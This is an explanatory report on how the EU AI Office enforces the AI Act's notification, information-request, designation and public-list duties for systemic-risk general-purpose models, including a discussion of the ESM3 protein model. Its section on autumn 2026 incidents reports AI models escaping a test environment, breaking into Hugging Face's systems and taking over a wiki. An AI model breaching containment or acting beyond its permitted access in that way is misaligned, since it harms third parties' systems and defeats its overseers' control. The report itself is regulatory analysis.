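The AI Office can do less after a model is released. It can order the developer to withdraw the model, but thousands of people may already have copies. This is a strong argument for the Commission's view that providers should notify before training.

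Companies that host copies of an open-weight model are generally not its provider, so if the original developer does not notify the AI Office about the model, usually nobody else has to, even if dozens of European companies offer it to customers.

### Developers without an EU office

CEPS doubts that requiring foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU achieves much for open-weight models. It argues that enforcement against DeepSeek showed that the requirement has little effect when copies of the weights spread outside a representative's control.

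That criticism applies more to limiting a model's spread than to notification. A representative cannot recall copies that have been released, but it can easily send the Commission a compute estimate. The difficulty is making a foreign company provide one. The Commission can fine the company, but may struggle to collect from one with no assets in the EU. It can also restrict the model in the EU, but that matters much less to a company that gives the weights away than to one that sells access there.

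Virkkunen said in October 2026 that the AI Office had sent binding requests for information to several Chinese companies, as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The report does not name the Chinese companies, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek or Alibaba is among them.

Such a request does not show that a company has notified a model. It may be weak evidence that the company has not, because according to Cornelißen, the requests sent in August went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

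Chinese developers may also have fewer models to notify than their models' performance suggests. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, stayed below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although its benchmark scores suggested otherwise. A developer that stays below the threshold through efficient training can reasonably say that the threshold does not require it to notify. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to designate the model based on its capabilities.

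## How the AI Office followed up: dialogues, information requests and designation

For the first year after notification became compulsory, the AI Office supervised providers mainly by talking to them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. By early December it had questioned dozens of companies, but it had not announced a fine, a finding of breach or a designation.

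### The first year: talks without sanctions

The technical compliance dialogues were meant to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the AI Office used them to assess compliance and clarify questions for providers. They also seem to have covered copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, mentions informal copyright questions that some companies did not answer.

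The Commission has not published a list of participants in the dialogues, the number of meetings or any results. It also has not said whether the dialogues covered notifications. Some probably did, because it would be hard for a provider and the AI Office to discuss the duties for systemic-risk models without agreeing on which models those are.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". He was well placed to know, but he speaks only from his own firm's experience, and a firm that regularly deals with the AI Office has little reason to criticise it in public. He also doesn't say whether the Office ever pressed a company about a missing notification.

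This approach was weak because companies could ignore it. Judging by who later received formal requests, about 20 companies had either published no training summary or not answered the informal copyright questions by August 2026. The Commission could already designate a model that a company had failed to notify, but it could not fine the company.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

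Four articles of the Act contain the main powers:

- Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand the access it needs to do so.
- Article 93 lets it request measures, from reducing a risk to withdrawing or recalling the model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The European Commission still describes dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. For example, an evaluation can follow if a provider's answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but it does not seem to have announced a formal evaluation of any model.

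#### Fines for failing to notify

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to notify a model. Article 101 covers infringements of the Act by providers of general-purpose models, and failing to notify is one, though the article doesn't mention it specifically. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the limit would be €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission has to take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so the fine for a notification that arrives a week late should be far below the maximum.

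Some news reports give higher limits. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for example, mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. That ceiling applies to AI practices the Act prohibits, not to a missed notification.

It is less certain whether the Commission can fine a breach that began before 2 August 2026. Suppose a company had to notify the Commission of a model by 16 August 2025 but did so only in February 2026. The Commission probably cannot fine the company, because the breach ended before Article 101 applied, and EU law generally rules out penalties that did not exist at the time of the breach.

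If the same company still had not notified by December 2026, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing and fine it for the four months since August. The company could reply that it committed the breach once, when the two-week deadline passed in 2025. The Commission's argument seems stronger, since the company still has to provide the information, but neither a court nor the Commission seems to have settled the point publicly.

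#### Finding models that nobody has notified

If the AI Office suspects that a provider has failed to notify a model, it can request the model's technical documentation under Article 91. That documentation must include the computing resources used for training, so a single request could be enough to show that the provider should have notified the model.

Finding out which company to ask is harder. In August 2026, the Commission opened a public complaint tool, a complaint channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a whistleblower tool, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The whistleblower tool looks the most useful for notifications, because the engineers who trained a model know how much compute it took.

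### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office most likely sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date, and it fits an interview Euractiv published on Wednesday 26 August, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq's date of Saturday 29 August is too late for the first requests, because Virkkunen had already disclosed them. The Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the technology blog TIC's en la Web.

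Accounts also differ on how many companies received a request. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, in addition to those that received questions about safety. But TecnoAndroid, in Italian, quotes the Commission's spokesman, Regnier, as saying that requests had gone to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", which suggests that the figure covers both groups.

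In October, Virkkunen gave a breakdown that supports Regnier's version. She said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. These are round figures, and they add up to roughly 30 only if few companies received both sets. Still, the early reports most likely gave the overall total as the number of copyright requests by mistake.

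The figure of about ten is also a clue to how many companies the AI Office considers providers of systemic-risk models. The number is probably somewhat higher, because Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had not sent requests to every provider and that it had already had a "very close dialogue" with some of them.

#### What the AI Office asked

The safety questions went to companies with the most advanced models. They concerned:

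- cybersecurity and the physical protection of the model, including how the company prevents people or AI from stealing it
- how much access outside evaluators get to the model
- what the company does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors use of the model after release

These are probably the additional Article 55 questions that Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models received. According to TVN24, the Commission also sent companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model.

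ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Virkkunen described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act. That goes further than Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't explicitly require them to use outside evaluators. The more specific commitment to external evaluation comes from the Code of Practice. The distinction matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which signed the Code, but a company that didn't, such as Meta, could object.

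The copyright requests asked companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and told them to provide detailed summaries of their training data.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute or notifications. The letters are not public, so the Office may still have asked one. It may also have had no need to ask companies that had already notified it.

#### Why the Commission withheld the names

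According to TecnoAndroid, Regnier declined to name the recipients because the letters were "simple requests for information" and the dialogue with all companies was continuing. This is reasonable at such an early stage, when naming a company could suggest that it had broken the law. But it also kept outsiders from learning which companies the AI Office treats as providers of systemic-risk models.

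The Commission initially kept the recipients' names secret. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked in August whether they had received requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had been in regular contact with the Commission, so a request does not show that a company had avoided the informal talks.

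#### Whether companies had to answer

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU enforcement, the Commission often starts with a simple request and follows it with a formal decision if the company does not cooperate. Euractiv describes a similar procedure here, in which the Commission can send a new request to a company that doesn't answer, then fine it if it still doesn't.

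Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that refusing a request is itself punishable, and Mondaq also says that companies can be fined for ignoring one. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission can fine a company after the first refusal but would normally ask again. Giving incorrect or misleading information is riskier than replying late, because it can lead to a fine even after a simple request.

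The question hasn't mattered so far for the safety requests. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. It is unclear whether all of the roughly 20 companies that received copyright questions have also answered.

### Incidents and follow-up questions in autumn 2026

The OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as 高 reports. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had had similar incidents, had each informed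 the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express. The officials were better placed to know when the Commission was told, though they also had an interest in rebutting the criticism. Even on their account, the AI Office depended on the companies to tell it what had happened, and there is no public evidence that it knew beforehand what the unreleased model could do. The Office might have learned from a notification that the model existed, but probably not that it could break into another company's systems.

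#### Does the Act apply to tests?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

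A Commission official argued that the Act covers escaped models that affect the EU market, but said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The official's anonymous remark to journalists seems to conflict with the Commission's guidelines, which call for notification before training. The official may have meant only the duty to report incidents. The guidelines carry more weight than the remark, but it would help if the Commission clarified the point.

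#### Missing reports

The Commission has been fairly open about incident reports. In September, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

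The same Euractiv article states that OpenAI had not reported its agents' takeover of a German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* contradicts this, citing the Commission, which had also told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv links its claim to an article from earlier that month, so it may have repeated outdated information.

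These cases concern a different duty, but they show that the Commission will sometimes tell a journalist that a named company has not filed something. It does not seem to have done so for a notification.

#### The questions of November

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Her remarks partly support Benifei's complaint, though not with regard to the Hugging Face incident.

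The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security practices as a result. Members of the Act's scientific panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Some media, including Punto Informatico, have called this an investigation. But Virkkunen said that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission could also open investigations, which implies that it had not yet done so. Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and the Commission seems to have announced neither by early December.

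### How designation works

The Commission can start the process either on its own initiative, for instance after reading a provider's technical documentation, or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must identify the provider and explain the facts and the reasons for the panel's concern.

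After an alert, the Commission first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then use its powers to request information or evaluate the model, or it may decide to do nothing. The alert does not itself classify a model as having systemic risk.

Next, the Commission has to establish that the model is a general-purpose model, because the Act does not allow it to designate any other kind. It then considers the criteria in Annex XIII:

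- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training dataset
- the training compute, or indirect signs of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how well it adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
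- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria, and it sets a numerical threshold only for business users, so the Commission has a lot of discretion. Reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption about the model's market impact, but does not automatically classify it as a systemic-risk model.

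Designation brings the same duties as notification. The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model from six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can apply from 1 September. If the Commission then upholds the designation on 1 November, the provider can apply again from 1 May 2028. The new reason most likely to succeed would often be that other models have since become much more capable.

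#### Has the Commission designated a model?

No designation or qualified alert seems to be public. Timing explains much of this for alerts, since the Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026 and Article 90 began to apply in August, together with the enforcement powers.

The panel also seems to be at an early stage. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, it was still scoping its first projects, on topics such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission's fairly detailed account of the meeting mentions neither an alert nor a designation. This is decent evidence that there had been no alert the Commission wanted to publicise, though the panel could have sent one confidentially.

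The Commission has been able to designate models on its own initiative since August 2025. It may have had little reason to do so if the leading companies notified it of their models.

### ESM3 as a test case

ESM3, a protein-design model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, shows how difficult it can be to designate a model below the threshold. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

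*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* focuses on the downloadable version because a malicious user could run it without supervision. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, beginning with forming the intention and ending with releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

#### How dangerous is it?

Peppin and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk of an attack. According to the paper, they would expect a tool to matter only if it could change the outcome by itself. The paper argues instead that small improvements at several steps add up.

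Simple arithmetic supports the reply. If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of seven independent steps, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the overall chance roughly doubles to 0.6^4 × 0.5^3, or about 1.6%.

But this works only if the tool helps at those steps, and the paper has not measured whether ESM3 does. Its ratings are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation. It also acknowledges that it compresses the practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, gaining laboratory access and avoiding detection, into a single step. If an attacker has almost no chance of overcoming these, doubling the overall chance of success still leaves it close to zero.

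#### Is it a general-purpose model?

The legal argument must first establish that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and this is its weakest point. In the paper's favour, recital 98 of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general. ESM3 can also perform several distinct tasks, such as predicting the structure of proteins, describing their function and designing new ones.

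The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model. ESM3 is a protein model, general only within biology, and does not generate human language, images or video. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are out of scope. The Commission chose language as a criterion because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects.

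The paper correctly stresses that the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment. But if the Commission designated ESM3 when its own guidelines suggested the model was out of scope, EvolutionaryScale would have a strong argument in court.

#### The compute figure

The paper also seems to attribute the wrong training compute to the version it examines. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The usual approximation gives a much lower figure:

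6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 165 times lower than the paper's figure and 15 times lower than the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. The paper's figure of about 10^24 FLOP fits the 98-billion-parameter version far better, for which the same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeated passes over the data could explain the difference.

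The argument is much weaker because the version anyone can download seems to fail the Commission's test on both compute and language, while the version that passes on compute is offered through an API with safety filters.

#### Would it pass under Annex XIII?

If the Commission accepted that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, the Annex XIII criteria would give it some grounds for designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. The annex names biological sequences as a type of input and output, so lawmakers evidently had such models in mind, and ESM3 was a leading model in its field.

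The Commission would still have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The paper treats help with some steps of an attack as a high-impact capability, but the Act defines such capabilities by comparison with those of the most advanced models. ESM3 can't write sentences or code, so it is hard to compare with GPT-6 Astra. The Commission would probably have to rely on ESM3's impact, for which there is little evidence so far.

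A designation might not change much in the short term either. ESM3 came out in 2024. If it was on the EU market before August 2025, EvolutionaryScale could have until August 2027 to meet the duties for systemic-risk models, by which time the downloadable version will have been available for three years.

#### Other ways to cover biological models

Despite its title, the paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. It describes designation as the easiest short-term remedy but favours revising the Commission's guidelines as well, for example by counting models that do a wide range of tasks within one scientific field. The Commission could do that without new legislation. Revising the guidelines first would be sensible, because a designation would then be easier to defend and other developers would know what to expect.

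The paper also suggests amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. This would solve the legal problem directly but take much longer. Another option is to add biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, though the paper acknowledges that these controls would do little about misuse within the EU.

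## The public list of systemic-risk models

Article 52(6) of the Act, as it appears on the European Commission's website, requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date. No such list seems to have been public by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty began to apply.

The Commission has to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when it publishes the list. It can therefore leave out details, and perhaps whole entries, but this hardly justifies publishing nothing. GPT-6 Astra is publicly known, for example, so OpenAI could not easily claim that the model's name is a trade secret.

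### What Article 52(6) leaves open

The article sets no date for the first version and no interval for updates. In 2025, the Commission could reasonably have said that it needed time to receive notifications and settle any challenges, but that explanation grows weaker every month because the first notifications were due by 16 August 2025. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the European Parliament or a member state could call on the Commission to act, and could go to the Court of Justice if the Commission did not define its position within two months.

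The article also doesn't specify what each entry must contain. It refers only to models, so a list of model names would apparently comply, even without the provider, training compute or notification date.

Even on a list of names, a single entry could cover several products, because the Commission counts everything a company builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If an entry gave only the first product's name, customers using a later version would not know whether it was covered. Listing every release name in the entry would avoid this and would show, for example, whether GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol count as one model or two.

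#### Unreleased and contested models

It is unclear when a model should first appear on the list. For example, a hypothetical company might notify the Commission on 10 March 2026, pass the compute threshold on 13 May, release its model on 22 June and learn on 20 July whether its challenge had succeeded.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class from the moment it meets the condition. Between 10 March and 13 May, the Commission therefore knew about the model but had no reason to list it. For the next 40 days, the model was in the class but unreleased. Under a literal reading of Article 52(6), it would go on the list during that period, and the company would have to rely on the protection of confidential information to keep it off. Under the stricter reading of the Act, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so the question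 would not arise until 22 June.

The model was then on the market for four weeks while the Commission considered the challenge. A pending challenge does not remove a model from the systemic-risk class, so the model should apparently have been on the list during this time. If the Commission accepted the challenge on 20 July, it would have to remove the model from the list.

The timing is different for models that the Commission designates. A model designated under the Annex XIII criteria joins the class when its provider learns of the decision. But if the Commission designates a model because the provider failed to notify the Commission about it, the Commission considers the model to have been in the class since it met the condition. A model newly added to the list could therefore be one that should have been listed a year earlier.

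#### Older models

Read literally, Article 52(6) also covers models that were on the market before August 2025, because the transition period does not seem to affect their classification. On this reading, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would already belong on the list.

The Commission may not have official compute figures for these models, because their providers don't have to notify it yet. It could list Llama 3.1 405B using Meta's published figures, but it would have to rely on outside estimates for most closed models. Listing only the models whose compute is public would penalise companies for disclosing it.

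The Commission could instead list only models that providers have notified or that it has designated. This list would be easier to defend but would leave out most of the models that Epoch AI counted above the threshold, at least until August 2027. The Commission would need to state clearly that the list omits these models, or readers would assume they are not systemic-risk models.

### Whether a list exists

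On 25 October 2026, the European Commission's page on Article 52, the obvious place to link to the list, had a link to the guidelines but none to a list. The Commission's answers to frequently asked questions covered classification and notification at length in April 2026 but did not mention a list either.

The Commission's responses to the press also suggest that it had not published a list. It declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, and at first would not name the companies that had received information requests. A public list would have answered part of both questions, and journalists would probably have cited it. The Commission could have published one on an obscure page, but it would be of little use there to the companies and researchers who need it.

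One legal-summary website claims that the AI Office named three models in May 2026, but it cites no source, and no official decision seems to support the claim.

#### What the Commission has said about timing

The European Commission does not seem to have announced a date for the list or explained why it has not appeared. Its guidelines give a starting date for decisions on challenges and designations, but no date for the list.

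One possible reason for the delay is the review of the compute threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it might have to remove some models soon after listing them. Another possible reason is that some notifications are missing. The Commission describes notification as one of the more straightforward duties and expects providers to notify "without any further delay". The word "further" could mean that some providers were already late, but the phrase may just be standard wording.

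Neither reason would justify waiting indefinitely. The Act requires the Commission to update the list, so it could publish an incomplete version and correct it later.

### Public records that are not the list

Several public records look like the list or contain some of the same names.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains | What it cannot show about notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The Commission | Companies that have signed the Code | Which models a company has notified, or whether it has any to notify |
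| Signatories of the code on AI-generated content | The Commission | More than 180 organisations that have signed a code on marking and labelling | Whether an organisation develops a model at all |
| Training-content summaries | Each provider | A description of the data used to train a general-purpose model | Whether the model is in the systemic-risk class |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | The Commission, with the member states | AI systems that their providers register because of how people will use them | Anything about the status of the underlying models |
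| Epoch AI's model data | Epoch AI | Models with estimates of their training compute, where available | Whether a model is on the EU market, or whether its provider has notified it |

#### Signatories

Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are easy to confuse with providers of systemic-risk models because the best-known names are the same. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) mentions OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories on the Commission's published list. It also cites experts who say a developer's name is not enough to work out which duties apply, because these depend on the type of model and when it reached the market.

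More companies can sign the Code than have a duty to notify. According to the European Commission, any provider or "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model can sign by emailing a form. A senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company should sign the form. A company without a systemic-risk model may also take on the Code's safety commitments voluntarily, so a start-up could sign the whole Code before it has trained a model near the threshold.

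The code on AI-generated content is a separate document that helps companies meet the transparency rules in Article 50, such as the requirement to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission published its first list of signatories alongside the start of enforcement. The Brussels Times covers that list and the rules for systemic-risk models in the same article. A reader could easily mistake the list of signatories for the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires.

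That publication shows that the Commission can release a long list of names. But those organisations had volunteered to sign a public code. A company does not choose whether its model is classed as systemic-risk, and the Commission may know that the model belongs in that class only from confidential information.

#### Summaries, systems and estimates

Training summaries have the advantage of concerning individual models. However, they also cover models far below the threshold, such as Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2.

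The database of high-risk systems is easy to confuse with the list of systemic-risk models because "high risk" and "systemic risk" sound alike. A company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-5.5 would register the tool as a high-risk system, while OpenAI would notify the AI Office of the model. Neither step would replace the other. The European Commission now says the duties on high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment will start in December 2027, so the database will probably contain few such entries before then.

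Epoch AI's data come closest to the missing list because they name individual models and include estimates of their training compute, but they are the least official of these records. A researcher can combine them with training summaries and signatures to identify models that companies have probably notified, though this works well only for recent flagships far above the threshold.

### Arguments for and against publication

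The list seems to have drawn little public debate. The interests on each side are still fairly clear, and they depend largely on how detailed the list would be. A minimal version would give only the provider and name of each released model, for example "OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra".

#### Companies that build on a model

The best argument for publishing the list is that other companies' duties can depend on whether a model is classified as having systemic risk. This matters most for companies that modify a model without knowing how much compute its developer used.

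Suppose a company uses 10^23 FLOP to modify an open-weight model. The original developer has not disclosed the training compute, and the company cannot estimate it. Under the guidelines' fallback rule, the limit depends on the class of the original model:

- If the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company is far below it and does not become a provider.
- If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The company has used three times as much and becomes a provider, with its own documentation and copyright duties.

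The two limits differ by a factor of 100, and the company can't choose between them without knowing the original model's class. It could ask the developer, but might not get an answer.

A company that builds an application on an open-source model without modifying it also needs to know the model's class to tell whether it can insist on documentation about the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer generally has to provide this documentation only if the model is in the systemic-risk class.

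A minimal list would help in both cases if it included the model. If the model was missing, the company could draw a conclusion from its absence only if the list was complete. A list without older models would be incomplete, so the company in the example could wrongly assume that the lower limit applied. The Commission could largely solve this by marking which older models it had not yet assessed.

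#### Checking compliance

Providers initially decide for themselves whether a model is in the systemic-risk class. Mätzler infers from the August information requests that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked their models against the criteria. A public list would let researchers compare the results of these checks with their own estimates and ask about differences.

A minimal list would not give the date of notification, so readers could not use it to check whether a provider had notified on time. Adding the date would be more sensitive than adding the name, because it would reveal roughly when a company had planned the training run and how long it took to turn the result into a product.

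Another possible argument for publication is that a list would give outsiders some limited help in finding models that companies had failed to notify. The help would be limited because a model could be missing for legitimate reasons. It might be below the threshold or not on the EU market, or its provider might have successfully contested the classification. Outsiders would often be unable to tell these cases from a breach.

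But people who know more than outsiders could use a public list to discover omissions they would otherwise not know about. An engineer who had worked on a large training run might notice that the resulting model was missing from the list and report this through the Commission's whistleblower tool. A company building on the model could also file a complaint, though it would have to give reasons.

#### Commercial secrets

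Companies have good reasons to keep the compute estimates in their notifications confidential. The European Commission promises to protect business secrets that it obtains through supervision, as well as information that relates to public safety and security.

A minimal list would leave out the compute estimates but could still reveal something about compute. This would hardly matter for a flagship far above the threshold, because competitors already assume it is above. It could matter for a model such as Mistral Large 3, which might be above or below the threshold. If the model were listed, competitors could infer that Mistral had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens or more, unless the company had spent much of the compute on other things, such as generating private synthetic data. That rough lower limit would be useful to competitors, but lawmakers must have accepted some disclosure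 of this kind when they required a list of models in a class that depends mainly on compute.

Removing a model from the list could also be sensitive, because it could reveal that the company had persuaded the Commission that its newest model was not among the most advanced. The company might find that more embarrassing than being listed.

#### Unreleased models

The case for keeping a notification secret is much stronger before the model is released. Publishing it then would reveal the company's plans to competitors and investors. Early publication could also give companies a reason to notify as late as possible.

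A list of only released models avoids this problem almost entirely, but it would leave out models that companies use only internally, including any whose internal use counts as placing them on the EU market. Outsiders are least able to find out about these models by other means. The Commission could publish the total number of unreleased models that providers had notified, without names. With a dozen or so companies involved, that number would reveal little about any one of them.

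#### Contested classifications

A provider that contests a classification may object to its model being listed publicly before the Commission has decided. Customers could take "systemic risk" to mean that the model is unsafe, even though the classification mainly reflects the model's capabilities. If the provider later won, the Commission could remove the model from the list, but the provider may already have lost sales.

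Leaving contested models off the list would be worse. The Commission has no deadline for its decision, so a provider could keep its model off the list for a long time by filing a weak challenge. Meanwhile, a company modifying the model would have no way to know whether it was classified as a systemic-risk model.

It would be better to list contested models from their release and remove them if the challenge succeeds. The Commission could add a note that a decision is pending, but only if the provider agreed, since the challenge itself may be confidential.
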